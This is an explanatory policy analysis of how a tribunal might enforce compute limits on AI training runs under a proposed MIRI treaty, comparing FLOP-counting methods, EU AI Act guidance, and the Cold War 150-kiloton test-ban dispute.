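# Whether a tribunal could tell permitted from prohibited AI training runs

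## What would a tribunal have to decide about a disputed training run?

A training limit is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation, or past a set level of capability. Several draft treaties contain one, but no treaty in force does. If such a treaty took effect and one state accused another of breaking it, a court, an arbitral panel, or a council of the treaty's members would have to settle the dispute. From here on, "tribunal" means any of these bodies.

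The dispute would be about a training run, the long calculation that sets a language model's parameters. A model consists largely of these parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips at once. People can disagree about where one run ends and another begins.

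Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training is the first large-scale stage, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. Post-training is any training after that, for instance to make the model follow instructions or reason better. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at a given moment, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Inference, which means using the finished model to answer questions, does not change the parameters. It runs on the same chips as training, so a busy data centre is not proof of training.

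The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it uses. Each FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Larger models and longer texts both need more steps, and a common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six. The NVIDIA H100, a chip built for AI work, can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training never reaches that maximum, and engineers call the share it does reach utilisation.

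### Agreements in late 2026

Calls to slow AI development increased in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between states. At the end of that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

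The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue, which Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported would meet by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese text that calls them an "AI Dialogue", though the two are otherwise almost word for word the same. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The difference is harmless in a press statement, but if it appeared in a treaty, a tribunal would have to decide whether the parties had promised to limit "super intelligence" or AI.

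The US-China agenda on AI is modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Specialists VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for reporting incidents, not comprehensive governance. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, pointed out that even this would require the two sides to agree on a threshold for reporting.

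When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither statement limits training, and Trump had told the other Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (*Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, Daily Sabah).

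### The limits in the MIRI draft

The question has to be answered using a proposed agreement, because none is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out such an agreement article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They describe their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

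The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold, and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and these ceilings, a state must report the run before it starts and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The run may begin only after on-site inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing.

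Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The ceiling is low by industry standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by the middle of that year. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

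The draft leaves room for dispute over which models its post-training ceiling covers. It defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. In the commentary, the drafters explain that they meant the 10^23 ceiling for those older models, many of which anyone can already download. A state that had pre-trained a new model under the treaty could therefore argue that the lower ceiling was never meant for that model. The stated purpose partly supports this argument, but the wording of the definition contradicts it.

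### Who would judge

Under Article XI of the draft, a state that suspects a violation first sends an inquiry to the other state, which has five days to answer. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the agreement's Executive Council may then act as a neutral arbitrator, supported by its specialist staff, the Coalition Technical Body. If the Council confirms a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violating state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from trade restrictions to cyber and military attack.

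The Council initially has two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all its "proactive" decisions, and a proposal fails without it. Under that rule, the Council could find either country in breach only if that country voted for the finding.

A lawyer might resist this reading by arguing that a ruling on past conduct is not a "proactive" decision. That would gain very little on a two-member Council, where a majority needs both votes, including the accused's. A better remedy would be to stop the accused from voting, much as Article 27 of the UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some Security Council votes. But with only two members, this would leave the decision to the accused's chief rival, which may well be the accuser. Only a larger Council would avoid both problems, and the draft allows the Council to grow.

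Gathering evidence through a challenge inspection, meaning a visit at short notice to a suspected site, also requires the Council's consensus, and the inspected state must accept the individual inspectors. The website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a version of the agreement, traces the draft's Article XI to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, no single government can block a decision or an inspection. Its council of 41 states decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of them vote to stop it.

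Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power as a reflection of geopolitical realities, since the agreement is worthless unless both the United States and China join. Precedent also supports them, because the treaties on intermediate-range and strategic nuclear missiles left verification to the parties themselves. The draft gives both countries everything the Technical Body learns, unfiltered, on top of what their own intelligence services collect, so each would have a fair chance of learning about a large breach by the other.

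Under Article I of the draft, the purpose of settling disputes is to "minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". The Council cannot rule, however, on a dispute between its own two members, which is the kind most likely to end in an attack between great powers. It can rule on disputes about other states if both members agree, but either member could veto a ruling against a state it is on good terms with.

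The International Court of Justice in The Hague could decide a dispute between states, but under Article 36 of its Statute it has jurisdiction only over states that have accepted it, whether for a single dispute, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration. The United States withdrew its standing declaration in 1985, during a case Nicaragua had brought against it, and the People's Republic of China has none. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a dispute go to the court only by mutual consent, and a state that expects to lose has little reason to consent.

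An arbitral panel, which states set up for a single case, also rests on consent, but states can give that consent before any dispute arises. China did so when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In 2016 a panel under that convention ruled largely for the Philippines in its dispute with China over the South China Sea, although China had refused to take part. China rejected the award and has not complied with it. Other governments can still cite the panel's reasoned finding, whereas a deadlocked council would produce no finding at all. A training treaty would need a clause giving advance consent to arbitration from the start, and Trump's remark in Shenzhen suggests that Washington would not welcome one at present.

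### State A, State B and the five findings

Suppose that the consent exists and a tribunal is sitting. An invented case with fixed numbers shows what it would have to decide.

State A declares a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, in which a model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of text. (The FLOP figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.) State B alleges that the run took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, on 2,048 H100s working for 20 days. At their maximum rate, those chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so B assumes 40 per cent utilisation. Later, A trains the same model twice more, using 8 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Both states are parties to the agreement in the MIRI draft, with its thresholds as written.

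A ruling against A would need five findings.

1. *A training run took place.* The draft counts any process that optimises a model's parameters and leaves inference out. A's declaration settles the point for the main run, but only in part. If the 2,048 chips spent some of the 20 days answering users' questions, that work was not training and B's total shrinks. Had A declared nothing, most of the case might turn on this finding.

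2. *State A answers for it.* Under Article IV a state must neither conduct a prohibited run nor "permit" one by any entity within its jurisdiction. If A's own laboratory did the training, there is little to discuss. If a private company did it behind the government's back, the word "permit" has to carry a lot. Article I has each party prohibit and prevent dangerous development, which sounds like a guarantee of the result. Yet Article IV also obliges a state that discovers an oversized run on its soil to halt and report it, and few governments would report anything if the report amounted to a confession. Runs that cross borders are harder still. In their notes on the separate ban on research, Scher and colleagues imagine a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and they want each state to answer for its own part. The training ban has only the phrase "within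 its jurisdiction" to deal with that.

3. *The run was too large, or under another kind of treaty too capable.* The tribunal does not have to choose between 9 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^24. It has to decide whether the total exceeded 10^24, and A could lose even if B's estimate is well off. A could also lose on its own figures. Each later round stays under the post-training ceiling of 10^23, but together they come to 1.6 × 10^23, and with the original run to 1.06 × 10^24. If the later rounds count as one run, or all three do, A has broken the limit without misreporting a single operation. Under a treaty that banned a capability, none of these sums would decide the case, and the tribunal would have to ask what the model can do.

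4. *No exception or permission covers it.* The Technical Body may authorise carve-outs for such things as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP, subject to a veto by either Council member. A would have to produce the authorisation and show that this run fell within it; a plea afterwards that the model was harmless would not do. Permission matters below the ceiling as well. At 9 × 10^23 FLOP the main run is ninety times the size at which approval becomes compulsory, and each later round is eight times that size. So A could win on the total and still be in breach for want of two inspectors' signatures. If it has the signatures, they approve a plan and an estimate that A supplied in advance. They do not prove how much computation the run went on to use.

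5. *The rule was in force on the relevant date.* The thresholds can move. Where delay would pose a security risk, the head of the Technical Body may change them at once, for thirty days, after which the change lapses unless the Council approves it. A 20-day run fits inside that window. If the ceiling fell to 8 × 10^23 on the twelfth day, A's declared run would have been lawful when it began and over the limit when it ended, and the tribunal would have to say which moment counts. The model's own date of birth matters even more. Because all training of a model older than the agreement is post-training, A's main run would face a ceiling of 10^23 if it had started from such a model's parameters, and the figure that A itself declared would be nine times too high.

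## Can a limit on computation be measured closely enough to enforce?

State A puts the training run's total at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and State B puts it at 1.4 × 10^24, but both could be honest. A data centre has no meter that shows the total, so each state estimates it, using different methods and different facts.

### Two ways to count

The architecture method estimates computation from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. For each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. These add up to the six in the rule of thumb, on which A's declared total is based. Only A knows the model's size and the amount of text for certain.

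The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's maximum rate, the training time in seconds, and utilisation. In the worked case, the first three factors multiply to about 3.5 × 10^24. B may be able to count the chips and the days from outside, but it has to guess the utilisation.

| Utilisation | Total FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9 × 10^23 | A's declaration |
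| 28.5% | 1 × 10^24 | the treaty limit |
| 40% | 1.4 × 10^24 | B's assumption |
| 100% | 3.5 × 10^24 | the chips' theoretical maximum |

If the two states agree on the chips and the days, the ruling depends only on this number. A has broken the limit if the number is above about 28.5 per cent, and A's own figure is less than three percentage points below that.

A's 26 per cent is low but not absurd. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to calculate its figure. The architecture method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, which implies about 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit maximum. A developer with a slow network between its chips, or with badly tuned software, could do worse. B also assumes that the chips trained round the clock for 20 days. At B's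 own 40 per cent, 14 days of training would have kept A just under the limit.

The commentary on the MIRI draft gives no evidence of how much computation a real cluster performs. Scher and colleagues say that sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, which in effect assumes 100 per cent utilisation. At 40 per cent, it would take about 18 days. Their assumption is sensible for estimating the most that a small cluster could do.

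Even the word "utilisation" can mislead. The monitoring software supplied with the chips usually shows the share of time in which a chip was doing any work at all, so a chip can show 100 per cent while doing 30 per cent of its maximum arithmetic. If A's engineers handed over genuine logs showing 95 per cent and a tribunal put that number into the hardware formula, it would wrongly find a breach.

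Analysts who have only public information often cannot tell whether a model was trained with more computation than a given limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that were possibly above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Nearly two in five of these models were therefore uncertain cases. Inspectors would have more information, but they would still need a rule about which computation to count.

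### What counts as an operation

The MIRI draft measures FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done", a definition that is unclear in practice. The nearest thing to an official manual is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to decide which developers have extra duties, and presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, so developers have to know how to count. The annex accepts both the architecture method and the hardware method. It differs from the draft on several points, some of which would be enough to decide the worked case.

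*Number formats.* Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of format. The MIRI draft uses either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching from 16 bits to 8 therefore doesn't lower the count, but switching to 32 raises it. The draft does not say how to convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent. If the tribunal borrows the draft's formula for rating chips, which weights operations by bit length, one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones. A would then cross the limit if it did more than about 11 per cent of its 9 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers. The Commission's count for the same run would still be 9 × 10^23.

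The number format also affects the hardware method, because an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If A trained in 8 bits, the chips' maximum for the 20 days doubles to 7 × 10^24, and B's estimate, which assumes 40 per cent of that maximum, would be 2.8 × 10^24.

Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so calculating its training compute from the larger number would overstate it eighteenfold. An inspector who looked only at the size of a checkpoint file could easily make this mistake. The draft's phrase "operations done" implies the smaller number, and the Commission offers the six-times formula only for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

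Adjusting the parameters requires the intermediate results of the prediction step. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. At the extreme, this adds a whole second prediction step, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission tells developers to exclude the repeated work, but the draft seems to include it, since the chips did perform the operations. Including it would bring A's total to 1.2 × 10^24 operations and its utilisation to 34 per cent. This difference in counting is probably the most likely way for two honest states to end up on opposite sides of the limit.

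*Long passages.* The factor of six also omits the computation used to compare each token with the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission therefore reserves the formula for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. Every modern language model meets this definition, since parameters number in the billions and passages seldom exceed a million tokens.

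The footnote looks like a mistake. The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, and that paper applies the test to a model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a model of A's size, the width would be about 10,000. On Kaplan's formula, training on passages of more than about 13,000 tokens would add over 11 per cent to the computation and take A past 10^24. Developers usually train on long passages only for a short stage near the end, so the real addition would probably be smaller.

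*Failed and restarted work.* When hardware fails, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. The Commission's general rule is to count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, which probably excludes the lost steps. But the draft covers any process that "optimizes" parameters, and those steps did that before the failure. If they count, A would reach the limit if it had to repeat about 170 billion of its 1.5 trillion tokens.

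Before the main run, developers try out many settings on smaller models. The Commission does not count research that improves the final model only through what people learned from it. The draft's definition of a training run expressly includes large-scale searches for good settings if they update parameters. Whether such a search belongs in the main run's total depends on what counts as one run.

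*Text written by other models.* The Commission is stricter than the draft here. A developer that trains on privately generated text must count the computation used to generate it, including discarded samples. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If A had produced 500 billion of its training tokens with another model of the same size, that would add 10^23 FLOP and put A exactly on the limit. The draft treats generating text as inference and does not count it.

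A treaty could settle all these points in an annex of a few pages, and the Commission's list shows that officials can write one. The annex would need updating, since methods change so fast that the Commission says no exhaustive list is feasible.

### A tolerance of 30 per cent

The Commission asks developers for an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent, and requires them to document their method and assumptions. If the tribunal allowed the same margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^23 to 1.17 × 10^24 for A's estimate of 9 × 10^23, and from 9.8 × 10^23 to 1.82 × 10^24 for B's estimate of 1.4 × 10^24. Both ranges include the limit. The tribunal could be certain that A was within the limit only if its estimate were below about 7.7 × 10^23, and certain that A was over it only if the estimate were above about 1.43 × 10^24.

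The margin is suitable in Europe, where developers that cross the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. A treaty under which a breach may lead to sanctions or an attack needs a smaller margin, at least for runs near the limit.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

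The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled in this way for more than a decade. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Politics determined the number. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 before the Soviets could reply, because the defence secretary would accept no less. A member of the negotiating delegation recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that he and his colleagues had left the figure to the two leaders and expected something between 100 and 300 kilotons.

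Neither country could measure the other's explosions directly. Each recorded the seismic waves and converted their size into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the energy well, so the American formula overestimated the yield of Soviet tests there. The US government had reason to know how large the error could be, because it had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965 and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

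When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the formula needed a correction for geology. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990, and van der Vink and Paine trace those accusations to the halved correction.

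The accusers thought even half was too much. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, described the correction as a way of explaining violations away. It claimed that the Carter administration preferred not to confront Moscow, so it changed its assumptions to make tests of about 300 kilotons count as lawful. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that Washington had overestimated the yields by failing to account properly for the geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, added that the right procedures had appeared in the American scientific literature before the treaty negotiations.

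*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), prepared for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, is the fullest technical assessment. It distinguishes random error, which scatters measurements of an explosion's yield on both sides of the true value, from systematic error, which pushes them all the same way and can come from wrong assumptions about the geology. Combining independent methods reduces random error. If one method is accurate to within a factor of 2, three such methods together are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Combining methods doesn't remove systematic error, so someone has to calibrate the site by measuring an explosion there whose yield is already known.

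With suitable corrections, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same methods. This is expected when countries often test close to the limit, because half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure higher. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. Its project director, van der Vink, later co-wrote the 1993 article, so the two works are not independent. But the office also cites statistical studies that reached the same conclusion, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no obvious interest in finding the Soviet Union compliant.

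Defense Department witnesses made the uncertainty sound worse than it was when they told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that, with an error factor of 2, fewer than one in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would be measured at 150 or less.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out the verification arrangements in a joint experiment. In Nevada, with Soviet scientists watching, CORRTEX measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The State Department insisted that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had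 measured 140 kilotons, exactly the planned yield. The experiments nonetheless led to ratification of the treaty in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, with both seismic and on-site measurement in its protocol.

### Calibrating State A's cluster

B's 40 per cent utilisation figure has the same weakness as the Nevada formula. It may fit B's own data centres very well but A's badly, and that error would shift every estimate B makes of A's runs in the same direction. The remedy is again to measure on site, which would cost much less here than a nuclear test. Inspectors could run A's training code on A's 2,048 chips and count the tokens it processes. An hour would be more than enough to distinguish the relevant rates. A model of this size processes about 870,000 tokens a second at 26 per cent utilisation and about 1.35 million at 40 per cent, and the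 limit corresponds to about 965,000.

A cannot change how well rock carries a wave, but it can slow its software down for the inspectors' test. The tribunal would therefore also need proof that the code tested was the code A had used.

A could not use two of the arguments that cleared the Soviet Union. Seismologists could judge whether the pattern across some 200 explosions looked like cheating, whereas a tribunal may have only one training run to examine. The Office of Technology Assessment also argued that a cheat could not exploit random error because it could not know the direction of the error in advance. But a developer knows its own utilisation from the first hour of training. If A knows that B will assume 40 per cent, and A's engineers can reach 55, A can exceed the limit by about a third and still look lawful from outside.

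Under the so-called "whoops" clause, the parties to the 1974 treaty allowed each other one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly. Article IV of the MIRI draft has no such allowance. It has less need of one, since a developer can watch the computation count rise and stop the run, while nobody can stop a nuclear explosion partway. A clause that fixed the counting method and treated overshoots of a few per cent as minor would still spare the tribunal some pointless cases.

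### Does the number track the danger?

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a numerical limit: computation is "relatively easy to define and measure", and a number prevents disputes about the meaning of words. They cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent. Although fourteen years of argument followed that cap, the history supports them more than it hurts them, because the parties argued about the rock at the test sites, which data could resolve, and not about what "150" meant. A ban on "dangerous" training would give the parties nothing to calibrate. The claim that computation is easy to define is weaker, because the treatment of repeated work alone can change A's total by a third.

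The more serious objection is that the limit may stop limiting what models can do, because better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, in little more than a year, a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a model like DeepSeek-V3, which used three times as much. After four years it would match a run of 6 × 10^25. The estimate has wide error bars and covers a period when nobody was restricting research, but even a much slower rate would make the limit ineffective within a decade.

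Scher and colleagues acknowledge that computation is only an available proxy, and they set the limit low to leave a buffer. They would also restrict research into better algorithms and let the treaty's bodies lower the thresholds. The limit on computation therefore depends on a prohibition on research, which is far harder to quantify.

Europe may have to raise its threshold, whereas a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models would have to lower its own. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to identify the most advanced models, but as computation gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models exceed it. Training at that level cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 dozens of models were about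 to pass the threshold.

Neither change is easy to make. The Commission can update the threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among its priorities for the year. Experts and governments were pressing for an update, but in April the Commission had not committed to one, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 10^25. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments to the Act that took effect in July did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Under the MIRI draft, any lasting change would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing.

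The 150-kiloton limit also became less useful over time. Both countries could test larger weapons for almost two years before it took effect, and the United States used that time to collect the data it needed for its next generation of warheads. Later, more accurate missiles made very large yields less important, and better methods of extrapolating from small tests reduced the need for large ones. By the time the two governments agreed on how to measure 150 kilotons, it mattered much less whether anyone exceeded the limit. A tribunal's ruling on State A's 10^24 FLOP could likewise be correct but matter much less, because the tribunal must apply the number in the treaty even if training a dangerous model no longer takes that much computation.

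## When do several pieces of training count as one run?

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft applies to "any training run", not to all the training a developer gives a model. A model's parameters store the results of training, so a developer can stop, wait a year and continue from the same point. Unless the treaty counts these periods of training together, a state could use several permitted runs to build a model that it couldn't legally train in one. But a treaty that counts too much together would also prohibit a university from downloading a model and improving it a little.

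### What the MIRI draft adds together

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, "including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning" and several other methods. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better answers.) The next two definitions treat pre-training and post-training as separate runs. Pre-training is "the training run by which" the parameters first take shape, and post-training is "a training run executed after" it. These definitions make it difficult for State B to read the list as the parts of one long run, and no clause adds separate runs together.

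A literal reading of these definitions would let a state pre-train a model with just under 10^24 FLOP and then post-train it with just under 10^23 FLOP as often as it liked. Ten such rounds would double the total. Each would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, so the safeguard against these larger rounds is the inspectors' power to refuse. Rounds below 10^22 FLOP need neither a report nor approval, and a hundred of those would also double the total.

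The drafters probably meant to limit the sum across pieces of training, since they describe the restriction as a limit on "total training FLOP" in the paper's summary of the agreement. But they did not use that phrase in the definitions.

Article V regulates hardware, so its bans on splitting and rotating chips do not fill the gap. It requires states to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. States may not break up a cluster to escape this duty, link smaller stocks of chips into an undeclared cluster, or rotate chips among sites "to defeat monitoring". These bans would help B if A had hidden its chips, since B could then win without proving how much computation the chips performed. But if A did all its training on declared chips, Article V does not apply to the two later rounds.

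One of the bans also covers conduct that looks harmless. States may not reassign chips "to cause" a cluster to drop below the threshold. A ministry with 20 H100s that gave five to a university to avoid inspections would break this rule, even if nobody ever trained a model on the chips.

### Training divided among sites

A developer can spread a run over several sites by giving each site a copy of the model. Each copy trains on different text, and the sites periodically average their changes and continue from the result. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that recent methods of this kind could let developers train very large models on scattered hardware, without the big data centres that regulators watch for.

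All computation on the same parameters should count as one run, wherever the chips are. The draft already comes close to this rule, because its definition of a training run does not mention location, and its definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are and however slow the connection. A prohibited run is still prohibited if its chips are spread out, though it is harder to find.

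A could object that each site trained its own model, and that averaging models is not training. The objection is weak if the sites averaged their models every few hours, because then no site had a finished model. It is stronger if two teams worked separately for months and merged their models once at the end. The draft does not say whether both models' training totals count toward the merged model. The European Commission's guidelines require a developer that merges or averages models to count the training of each.

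The European rule would have odd results if a treaty adopted it. A researcher could break the limit without training anything, by downloading two public models, each trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and averaging them on an ordinary computer. The merged model would have a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The draft's cluster definition can also cover people it shouldn't. Hospitals sometimes train a shared diagnostic model by the averaging method because it lets each hospital keep its patients' records on its own machines. Twenty hospitals with one H100 each would together form a covered cluster, and each chip would have to be in a declared facility. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise carve-outs for medical technology from the training limits, but not from the rules on where chips must be.

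### Training continued later

Europe and California both count a developer's later work on its own model together with the original training. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, and anything the developer later does to it, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same "lifecycle". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification counts towards it. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law, and the Act takes effect in January 2027.

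Even the European rule is unclear about whether training after release counts. In the AI Act's preamble, the compute total covers work to improve the model "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, developers should keep tracking the total throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues after release. If A had released its model after the main run, the preamble would support excluding the later rounds, but the guidelines would support counting them.

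Arms control offers a precedent for counting several events as one. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty treated several explosions as one test if they all took place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across, and it applied the 150-kiloton limit to their combined yield. Negotiators could use so narrow a rule because bombs set off an hour apart do not add up to a bigger bomb. Training does accumulate, even when two rounds are a year apart, so a state could get around a time limit by waiting between rounds.

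Without a time limit, though, the rule would eventually prohibit routine maintenance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then updates it every month with recent news and security fixes, using 5 × 10^21 FLOP each time. No update is large enough to need a report. After twenty months the total reaches 10^24, and the next update violates the treaty. A small allowance would solve most of this. For instance, the total could exclude the first 10^22 FLOP of updates to each model each month. A's later rounds are eight times that size, so the allowance would not exempt them.

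### Distillation and generated text

Distillation passes ability from one model to another without copying parameters. An existing model, the teacher, generates text, and the developer trains a new model, the student, to predict it. To imitate the teacher more closely, the developer can also train the student on the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computation used to train the teacher. Anyone can download many of the models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a state under the treaty would have many possible teachers.

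Suppose an older model with 400 billion parameters generated 200 billion of the 1.5 trillion tokens that A trained on. Generating them took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would not count this compute, but the Commission's rule for privately generated text would, and that alone would raise A's main run from 9 × 10^23 to 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

Discarded samples can make the added compute much larger. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten. If A had also kept one sample in ten, generation alone would have taken 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the treaty's ceiling.

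Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible text, because the Commission accepts that nobody may be able to tell this text from other public text. This is realistic, since much of what developers now collect from the web comes from AI models. In a treaty, however, the exemption would be a large loophole, because A could post its 200 billion tokens online before training on them, and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would not be counted.

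Training the teacher takes much more computation. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on about 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, and developers commonly use several times that many tokens. The Commission counts this computation toward the student's total if the developer started from the teacher's parameters, but not if the student only learned from the teacher's outputs. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't reflect the danger very well, since the student gains abilities from the teacher either way.

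Counting the teacher's training in every case would be worse. A student project that used 10^21 FLOP, too little for anyone to report, would total more than ten times the ceiling if it had learned from such a teacher. The same might be true of any model trained on the open web.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 before later amendments, used a more selective rule. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation partly by whether the resulting smaller model had similar or equivalent capabilities. The cost threshold exempts student projects, but it would probably exempt A too, because A's main run took just under a million chip-hours, which cost two or three million dollars at typical 2025 rental prices. The definition also requires measuring what a model can do, which a limit on computation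 was supposed to avoid.

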